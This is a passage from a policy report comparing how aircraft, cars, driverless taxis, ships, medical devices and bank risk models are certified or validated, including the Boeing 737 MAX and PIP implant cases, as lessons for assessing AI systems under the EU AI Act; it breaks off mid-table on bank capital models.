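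As a remedy, Ferrario proposes a combined score for qualities such as accuracy, safety and fairness, divided into a few broad levels. A change within a level would not matter, but a drop to a lower level would prompt a new assessment. Fixed levels would make disputes easier to settle. The serious flaw in a combined score is that a provider could offset worse treatment of older patients with better accuracy overall. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary decline in one quality if the others stayed high, and would let the weights vary with the context and the designer. The AI Act sets separate requirements, and a system must meet all of them. Separate limits for each quality and each group would be just as clear and would not allow this trade-off.

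Ferrario argues that the act has no rule for deciding whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. The provider in the example has sold its software to twelve hospitals and clinics. If each adapts its copy, twelve different versions could be running under one assessment. If one of them harms a patient, the authorities need to know which of the other eleven share the fault.

Monitoring after sale could supply some of the missing measurements. Ferrario expected the Commission to issue a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The July amendment dropped the binding template, and the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template.

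Even good monitoring of a single product can miss a change that starts in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and a second uses that rating to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. The first provider releases a planned update that makes its ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives ratings on a different scale from those in its own tests. Its alarms may become less reliable, although its provider has changed nothing and its certificate is still valid.

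## Transport: aircraft, cars and ships

Aircraft makers often update a certified design instead of starting a new one, and regulators must then decide which parts to examine again. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, made serious mistakes in this decision for the Boeing 737 MAX. American car makers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles, and shipowners choose and pay private certifiers.

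### How regulators approve an aircraft design

A company that wants to sell a new airliner applies for a type certificate from the FAA or, in Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The company and the regulator first agree which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets each one. The company then carries out analyses, ground tests and test flights, and the regulator or its delegates accept or reject the results. The certificate covers only the design, so the factory also needs a production approval, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

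Unlike the AI Act, aviation guidance puts numbers on acceptable risk. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be. For large airliners the limits are roughly these:

| Effect of the failure | Highest accepted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, crew close to losing control | 1 in 10 million | B |
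| Major: much less safety margin, heavy crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slight extra workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| None | No limit | E |

In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is.

Engineers cannot confirm a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours by flying, since that would take three billion hours without a failure. They calculate it instead. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is invalid if one cause can disable both sensors, or if the software uses only one of them.

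Software doesn't wear out, so engineers don't assign it a failure rate. The industry standard, DO-178C, sets how much checking it needs, with 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. At level A, for instance, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The allowed failure rate and the amount of software testing both depend on how severe the maker thinks a failure would be. If the maker rates a failure as "major" when it could destroy the aircraft, the allowed rate is 10,000 times too high and the software gets too little testing.

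US law lets the FAA delegate checks to qualified people outside the agency. Under the Organization Designation Authorization scheme, Boeing selects some of its own employees to act for the FAA and pays their salaries. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that most aviation authorities delegate, because it gives them access to expertise they lack.

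### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 for approval of the MAX as a variant of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines and their new position made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them.

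Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, and Southwest had firm orders for 200 by 2017. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a June 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan.

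In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about it. No rule required them to tell the agency, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them did.

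In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS, which it had designed for high-speed manoeuvres, to low speeds, where the system could move the tail surface further. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Within hours of approving the redesign, it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed, believing that the system still worked as first designed. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

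FAA test pilots learned of the MCAS redesign in the last months of certification, according to *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, a news article in The Columbian about a review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know about the redesign, and recommended handing oversight of the system to Boeing.

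By then the FAA was delegating nearly all the certification work to Boeing. In late 2013 Boeing's delegates were responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans. Three years later they were responsible for 79 of 91, and by March 2017, when the FAA issued the certificate, they had all 91. The agency had originally kept final approval of MCAS but handed it to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

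In Halldale's *FAA-Boeing Launching MAX 2.0*, an FAA spokesman rejects the charge that Boeing certified itself. The agency says its staff put in 110,000 hours of work and flew or supported 297 test flights. Little of that work can have gone to MCAS, since several FAA engineers told the inspector general that they did not see a full picture of how the system worked until January 2019.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, triggered the flight-control software MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence caused a second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, to crash, killing 157 people. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

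#### How a changed system escaped a full review

Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a maker that updates an old design must meet the latest requirements for the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The rest can stay under older rules. The maker can also ask for an exception where meeting a new requirement would be impractical or add little safety. Boeing obtained an exception from the requirement for a crew alerting system, a display that ranks faults by urgency, after arguing that installing one in the 737 MAX would cost too much. In both MAX crashes, the pilots faced many confusing warnings at once.

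The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. The panel found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not require anyone to examine their combined effect or how they interacted with the crew. Nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. Boeing's documents on MCAS were so fragmented that the panel struggled to judge whether the company had demonstrated compliance.

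The panel thought delegation was safe with enough oversight, but it found that the FAA office supervising Boeing had too few specialists, some of whom had little experience with the technology in question. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived "undue pressure". More FAA specialists would not have helped those employees speak up, so the pressure needed a separate remedy.

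Most MAX aircraft also did not match their certified design. That design included an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing noticed the error in August 2017. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA accepted a plan to delay the fix until 2020, and Boeing did not tell its customers about the error until after the first crash. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was mandatory because it was part of the certified design.

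The Department of Transportation OIG's February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process in certifying the 737 MAX. This is more troubling for certification than rule-breaking would have been. An assessor could likewise confirm that an AI system meets every requirement and still miss a danger that arises only when its parts work together.

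### What the 2020 reform altered

Before the MAX could return to service, Boeing rebuilt the software to use two flight control computers at once, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, during this second certification, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots respond to an MCAS failure.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, sets against a long history of Congress encouraging the FAA to delegate. The act keeps delegation but restricts it:

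- Makers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how people will react.
- It must approve each employee whom a large manufacturer chooses to act on its behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with them.
- Manufacturers must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing hazards.

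If the first two provisions had been in force and Boeing had obeyed them, it would have disclosed the ten-second result and the 2016 redesign. Progress has been slower on the underlying Changed Product Rule. Updating it was the first of 14 recommendations in the audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which still lists the recommendation as open. Congress also softened one part of the act in 2022 by exempting the remaining MAX versions from a deadline for modern crew alerting.

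A better design review would still not detect manufacturing errors. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 because factory workers had not refitted its bolts.

There is now also some political pressure to certify aircraft faster. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill with support from both parties that would speed up type certification for electric air taxis and similar aircraft. The FAA could decide faster without weakening its checks, but it has little experience with these new kinds of aircraft.

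### Machine learning in aircraft

Under DO-178C, engineers are expected to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. That works poorly for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from parameters learned in training. EASA published its first proposal for AI in November 2025 and opened it to comment for three months. It covers both supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that EASA has left generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for later.

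The proposal is a general framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would write the framework into the rules for each field of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). Until such rules apply, a company that wants to put a neural network in an airliner has to agree with EASA on suitable evidence case by case.

A paper that EASA presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in 2026 indicates that this evidence must show that the system works safely within a declared operational domain, the conditions it was designed for. It must also show that the company controls how it collects, selects and labels its data. For a vision system used in landing, the declared domain might be daylight, dry runways and a range of approach angles.

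The July 2026 amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account in more of the aviation rules it writes. Aviation authorities continue to handle assessment and enforcement themselves, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

### Two ways to put a car on the road

In the EU, a car maker needs type approval before it can sell a model. The maker pays a testing organisation, called a technical service, to examine sample vehicles. A national authority then decides whether to approve the model, and every member state accepts its approval. The maker issues a certificate of conformity with each car, and the authority checks that production still matches the approved type. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this procedure with software that cut emissions only when it detected a test. After that scandal, the EU gave the Commission power to test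 cars itself and to fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

The United States has no such approval for vehicle safety. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys some to check. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report it within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall.

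Carmakers can introduce improvements faster under the American system because they don't need permission first, but some defects are discovered only after they injure people. Police and insurers record crashes, which helps NHTSA find those defects.

Neither system was designed for software that drives. American standards cover brakes, lights and airbags, but none requires a test of driving ability. A company can therefore add an automated driver to a car that already meets the standards without asking NHTSA for permission.

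### Approving an automated driver

The EU was early to adopt a dedicated procedure, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles such as shuttles on set routes and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer documents its safety case and safety management system. The approval authority audits both, tests the vehicles on a track and on public roads, and receives reports once they are in service. The regulation includes an indicative target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. As adopted, it allowed only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles per type per year.

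The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to car makers only through type-approval law, because vehicles, like aircraft, fall under Section B of the act's Annex I. ERTICO, a European transport industry partnership, is therefore misleading when it lists vehicle safety components among the products that must meet those rules from August 2028.

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for a broader set of rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls them the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, run a safety management system and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers.

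The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The forum also approved a parallel text for countries that do not use type approval, such as the United States, each of which must turn it into national rules. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation (FIA) welcomes both texts as a beginning but warns against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology. The warning is fair because a safety case depends on the examiner's skill, and few national authorities have examined one for a driverless car.

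Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself only if a named company accepts legal responsibility for how it drives. The benchmark is a "careful and competent" human driver, which is stricter than the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. A person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. The act also provides for independent investigators who, like aviation investigators, identify causes rather than assign blame. The government has been aiming to put the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

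In the United States, approval of driverless cars is left to individual states. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for deployment. A company that carries paying passengers also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission. The department reviews the company's evidence but does not run its own driving test comparable to European type approval. Its strongest power is to withdraw permission quickly. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her and dragged her about six metres. The department suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, saying that the company had withheld footage of the dragging.

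### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, provides the most evidence on an automated driver that no federal agency approved in advance. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

Waymo produced that figure itself. Outsiders can check part of it, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles and publishes the reports. The choice of comparison is harder to check, because human drivers do not report every minor injury crash and the result depends partly on an estimate of how many they leave out. Still, a gap of 82% is too large for modest errors of this kind to explain.

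The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used in their driving-miles calculation, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a firm comparison. The miles also come from many successive versions of the software. They show that Waymo has managed its updates well on average, but cannot establish that the latest version is as safe as the earlier ones.

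An average can also hide failures in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on slower roads and provide little evidence about freeways.

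By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Recalling an automated driver usually means updating the whole fleet's software. Once the company knows what to change, this is far quicker than calling cars into a garage.

Waymo's record is good evidence that a company can deploy a safe system without federal approval, but it does little to show that approval is unnecessary, because Cruise operated in the same state under the same rules. A federal examiner might have asked before deployment how the cars would behave at a closed freeway, but might also not have thought of that question.

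### Ships and their classification societies

Private certifiers have inspected ships since the eighteenth century, when London insurers wanted to know which hulls were sound. These certifiers, called classification societies, write technical rules for hulls and machinery, approve a ship's plans, inspect it during construction and survey it regularly afterwards, most thoroughly every five years. The owner chooses the society and pays it. An owner whose ship loses its classification will have trouble finding insurance or cargo.

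The societies also work for governments. International conventions make the country where a ship is registered, its flag state, responsible for the ship's safety. Many flag states have few inspectors and authorise the societies to issue official safety certificates on their behalf. The same surveyor may therefore check a ship for both its owner and its flag state.

In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. The ship held valid certificates from the Italian classification society RINA, which French courts later found partly responsible. In response to the spill, the EU tightened its supervision of classification societies, and it can fine them or withdraw their recognition.

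Port inspections provide a second check. Under an agreement that began among European countries in 1982, inspectors board foreign ships in port and can detain a dangerous one until the owner has repaired it. The results are public. Inspectors check high-risk ships more often, and a ship's risk rating depends partly on the records of its flag state and classification society. A society that passes bad ships therefore brings more inspections on all its customers, which gives careful owners a reason to avoid it.

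### Who checks, who pays and who can stop operation

| | Who sets the rule | Who checks before use | Who pays | Who can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airliner | FAA | FAA staff and the maker's delegated employees | Taxpayers for the staff, the maker for its delegates | FAA, by grounding the type |
| EU car | EU and UN | Technical service and national authority | Maker | National authority, by withdrawing approval or ordering a recall |
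| US car | NHTSA | Maker | Maker | NHTSA, through recalls |
| Driverless taxi in California | State agencies; no federal test of driving ability | Company, with state review of its application | Company | State agencies, by suspending permits; NHTSA, through recalls |
| Ship | International conventions, flag state and classification society | Classification society | Owner | Flag state, or port state by detention |

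A notified body under the AI Act most resembles a classification society, since its client also usually chooses and pays it. The maritime system compensates with inspectors who are independent of the owner and see the ship itself. Market surveillance authorities have a similar task for AI, but AI systems don't have to pass through anything like a port, where inspectors can board a ship.

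## Health: medical devices and AI software

In the European Union, the maker of a medical device chooses and pays the body that certifies it. In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether the device can be sold. Both systems now review AI software, much of it for reading medical images. The FDA's public files suggest that most of these programs reached hospitals without a trial on patients.

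### Risk classes and routes to market

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Makers of most class I devices, such as wheelchairs, assess their own products. Devices in the other classes must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated to certify them. For classes IIa and IIb, apart from some implants, the notified body audits the maker's quality management system and reads the technical files for a sample of its devices. For class III, it reads the technical file for every device.

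A program's class depends on the harm a wrong output could do. A program that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. Under the old rules, most stand-alone software was in class I, so notified bodies did not review it.

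Most devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. If there is no predicate and the risk is low to moderate, the manufacturer can request De Novo review and show that the device itself is safe and effective. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

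*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo review and two through premarket approval. Nearly half were eligible for third-party review, in which an accredited private organisation examines the application and the FDA makes the final decision.

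### One chest-scan program in both systems

Software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans would typically go through the two systems like this:

| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Probably class IIb | 510(k), with an earlier detection program as predicate |
| Evidence | Clinical evaluation based on published research and tests on stored scans, with a new clinical study if these leave gaps | Comparison with the predicate, accuracy on stored scans, and often a study of radiologists reading with and without the software |
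| Reviewer | Notified body | FDA staff, or a private reviewer with an FDA decision |
| Time | Commonly 13 to 18 months for a first certificate | FDA target of 90 days, not counting the maker's time to answer questions; often about five months in all |
| Duties after sale | Yearly audits, regular safety reports, serious incidents reported within 15 days at most, renewal after five years | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions reported, usually within 30 days; FDA inspections; no renewal |

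The program's European class is debatable. A missed tumour can be fatal, which supports class III, but the manufacturer will argue for a lower class because a radiologist also reads every scan. The class determines whether the notified body must review this program's file or may review another product from the same group as a sample.

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it clears. Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices, as Windecker and colleagues point out, so nobody outside the notified bodies can make a similar count of the evidence supporting European certificates.

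### What the FDA cleared AI devices on

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent count and covers every device on the FDA's list by 5 December 2025. The researchers searched the American public register of trials and linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial. In the abstract they describe all 34 trials as prospective, meaning planned before the data were collected, but in a table they list four as retrospective. Only three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Most of the others measured accuracy. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and three of the 34 trials.

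This count probably misses some trials, because the team took the registration numbers from the FDA's summaries, which don't include trials that start after clearance. Sweden's MASAI trial, for instance, tested a program that was already on the market, randomly assigning more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The radiologists with AI found more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read.

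Windecker and colleagues looked in the summaries for any clinical study, registered or not, and so found more.

| | Abulibdeh and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 1,357 | 903 |
| What they looked for | Registered trials | Any clinical study in the FDA's summary |
| Devices with one | 34 | 505 |
| Prospective, including randomised | 30 | 53 |
| Randomised | No separate figure | 12 |
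| Results by sex | 5 | 145 |
| Results by age | 4 | 117 |

Even by the more generous count, about 6% of devices had prospective evidence. The true share may be higher, because 259 of the 505 summaries that reported a clinical study did not give its design. Another 218 summaries stated that the maker had done no clinical study, and 180 did not mention whether one had been done.

Tests on stored scans are useful for this kind of software because they are cheap and can include thousands of patients with a known diagnosis, but they cannot show whether radiologists make better decisions with the software or whether patients live longer. Abulibdeh and colleagues also accept that a lack of public evidence does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA has monitoring data that it does not publish.

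The missing results by sex and age are harder to excuse. Hospitals normally record both with every scan, so a breakdown would take the manufacturer little work.

Hospitals have adopted some of the worst-performing software without FDA clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis warning model from the records company Epic, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in one evaluation and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Because the FDA never cleared the model, its failure is stronger evidence about the scope of FDA review than about its quality.

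### How gaps pass from one device to the next

A cleared device can serve as the predicate against which the next one is compared, so small losses in performance can add up. Suppose the first program finds 90% of tumours, and each later maker shows that its program is at most two percentage points worse than the one before. The fifth successor could find only 80%, even though every comparison succeeded. An FDA reviewer would probably notice a fall that large, since applications include absolute figures.

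Gaps in who was tested are easier to miss. If the first program was tested on few patients under 50, showing that later programs are equivalent to it is little evidence of how well they work for younger people. Each maker could run a broader test, but the requirement to show equivalence alone gives it no reason to. Windecker and colleagues note that a maker may even use a voluntarily recalled device as its predicate for comparison.

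De Novo review breaks the chain of comparisons to earlier devices, because the maker has to prove that the device itself is safe and effective. The FDA also uses the review to set testing requirements for all later devices of the same type. How well these requirements work depends on how well the agency foresees problems. With 22 De Novo decisions among 903 devices, much depends on a few early reviews.

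### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants under a CE mark. Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, audited PIP's quality system. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file. The file listed medical-grade gel from an American supplier, but PIP filled most of the implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone.

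TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and found little to criticise. It announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The auditors never had the implants tested and never looked at the business records, where they could have compared the gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold.

French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A court in Marseille sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. The FDA had inspected the same factory in 2000, when PIP was selling saline-filled implants in the United States, and sent the company a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults.

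PIP was bankrupt, and its insurer had covered only operations performed in France. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that the EU ban on nationality discrimination did not apply to that limit. Many women therefore tried to recover their losses from the certifier.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. The German courts referred her case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Schmitt* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient can claim damages from one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

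French courts disagreed over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found that it was and awarded more than 1,600 women an interim payment of €3,000 each. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment in 2015, finding that the company had done what the law required. France's highest civil court set aside the Aix ruling in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court, which found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Disputes over which women could claim continued after that.

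A notified body can thus owe damages for the same audits in one member state but not in another. The *Schmitt* ruling also gives assessors a reason to ask for fewer records, because their duty to investigate grows once they have seen a warning sign, and they will see fewer signs if they review fewer records. A legal duty to make certain checks in every case avoids this problem.

### Stricter control and a long queue

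The EU's 2017 medical device regulations created duties for notified bodies, which must now audit each manufacturer every year, visit without warning at least once every five years, and test product samples. They must also rotate their lead auditors and employ people with clinical expertise. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join national authorities in assessing candidate bodies.

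Many notified bodies dropped out or waited years for designation. The EU had roughly 80 for medical devices at the time of the PIP scandal and about 20 when the new regulation took effect in May 2021. By December 2025 there were 51, plus 19 for laboratory tests, according to the European Commission's 2025 proposal to revise the device rules.

Devices with old certificates needed new ones, so these few bodies faced a backlog. By October 2022 they had received about 8,100 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. Hospitals feared shortages, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadline for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class. As a result, products that had passed only the old checks could stay on sale years longer than planned.

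The European Commission's evaluation concluded that the regulations had made devices safer, but at high and often disproportionate cost. It also found that patchy clinical evidence limits how well the regulations can be shown to meet their safety goals, which makes the conclusion about safety less certain. According to Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, the evaluation also found delays in patients' access to devices.

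### The proposed revision

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to lighten the device rules. Certificates would no longer expire, and notified bodies would review devices periodically instead. For a maker's class IIa and IIb products, a notified body might review the file of just one device for a whole group or for the entire portfolio. It could audit remotely, and only every two years if there were no safety problems. It would make unannounced visits only for cause.

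Some of these changes are reasonable, since repeating a full certification for an unchanged syringe every five years achieves little. The change to unannounced visits is the hardest to defend. TÜV Rheinland saw no cause for a surprise visit to PIP, and such visits are useful precisely when the paperwork looks fine. National authorities would still get more help supervising notified bodies, and joint teams would check each body at least every two years.

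The European Commission expects savings of more than €3 billion a year but did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered one unnecessary. Companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 responses to its call for evidence, and consumer organisations sent one.

The proposal would also move some software to lower risk classes. Software that dropped to class I would normally no longer need a notified body, so it would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act's current test.

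The Commission also wants to move both device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, alongside cars and aircraft, which would make that test largely irrelevant for medical devices. The AI requirements would then reach devices mainly through device law. The July 2026 amendment to the act left medical devices in Section A, so for now the high-risk rules are still due to apply to them from August 2028. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe had praised Parliament for not weakening those requirements in its negotiating position. But the law firm Taylor Wessing, commenting on the provisional deal in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), expected the device revision to become the main forum for settling how the two laws fit together.

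The revision is not yet law. Parliament's health committee has approved a position that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament was due to vote in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). Health ministers reached agreement in the Council on 8 December (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). Parliament and Council still have to agree on a common text.

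TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing companies, opposes parts of the plan. In September, its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act. After the ministers' agreement, its *Medizinprodukte* criticised the Council's position for reducing independent checks and lowering safety requirements for AI. The association's members, including TÜV Rheinland, earn money from these checks. It instead proposes lighter and cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. That would need a better measure of quality than past audits, because PIP had a good audit record for ten years.

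## Finance: supervisors' approval of models and banks' own validation

Bank regulators license and supervise each bank as a firm, and expect people inside it to check the models it uses to approve loans, set prices or detect fraud. Regulators do not certify most of these models, even though they assign full-time teams to the largest banks. TÜV Rheinland, by contrast, visited PIP's factory eight times in ten years. Credit rating agencies sell outside opinions, but these are about borrowers and securities, not banks' models.

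### How a bank checks its own models

A buyer would learn less from a certificate for a credit model than from one for a lift, because the model's accuracy depends on which borrowers and loans it is used on. A model that works for one lender's mortgage customers may fail on another lender's credit cards. Models also need frequent adjustment. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) report that many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, which their staff must keep validating and recalibrating.

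A bank loses money if it underestimates its borrowers' risk, so it has a stronger reason to check its models than a maker of hiring software does. Deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue weaken that reason, because other people would bear part of the loss.

In 2011 American regulators set out how they expected banks to manage the risks of their models, in guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which retains the core practices. A bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, so it can see, for example, that five of them rely on the same house-price forecast. It normally validates each model before first use, but if it needs one urgently, it can use it with restrictions until validation is complete. The validators examine whether the design, data and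 assumptions make sense, and compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The bank then monitors whether the model still works as customers and markets change.

The regulators also expect "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get a model changed. Experts who lack that independence and standing can achieve little, as was the case with Boeing's delegated employees and MCAS.

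The new guidance, SR 26-2, is looser than the old, SR 11-7. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, generally by people with no stake in whether it passed. SR 26-2 lets the bank decide the timing and gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation. A validator who reports to the head of lending may well be rigorous, but will find it harder to reject a profitable model.

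SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

Models from outside suppliers are harder to validate because the supplier may refuse to share its code or data. The Federal Reserve still expects the bank to understand the model's design and monitor its results. Every bank that buys the model has to repeat this work without the same information. An independent assessor with access to the code could do part of the work once for all the banks, although each bank would still need to test the model on its own customers.

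### The models that need permission

Banks need approval in advance for the models they use to set their own capital requirements. Capital is the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the international Basel II rules, introduced in 2007, a bank can use fixed risk weights for its loans or, with its supervisor's permission, calculate the weights from its own estimates. In the euro area, the largest banks apply to the European Central Bank (ECB), which publishes a guide to how it judges their models (ECB, 2025).

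The basic calculation is:

capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

The bank uses its estimate of the probability that a borrower will default within a year in a formula that produces the risk weight. The figures below, from Behn and colleagues, are for an unsecured loan to a company, with standard values for the other inputs.

| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
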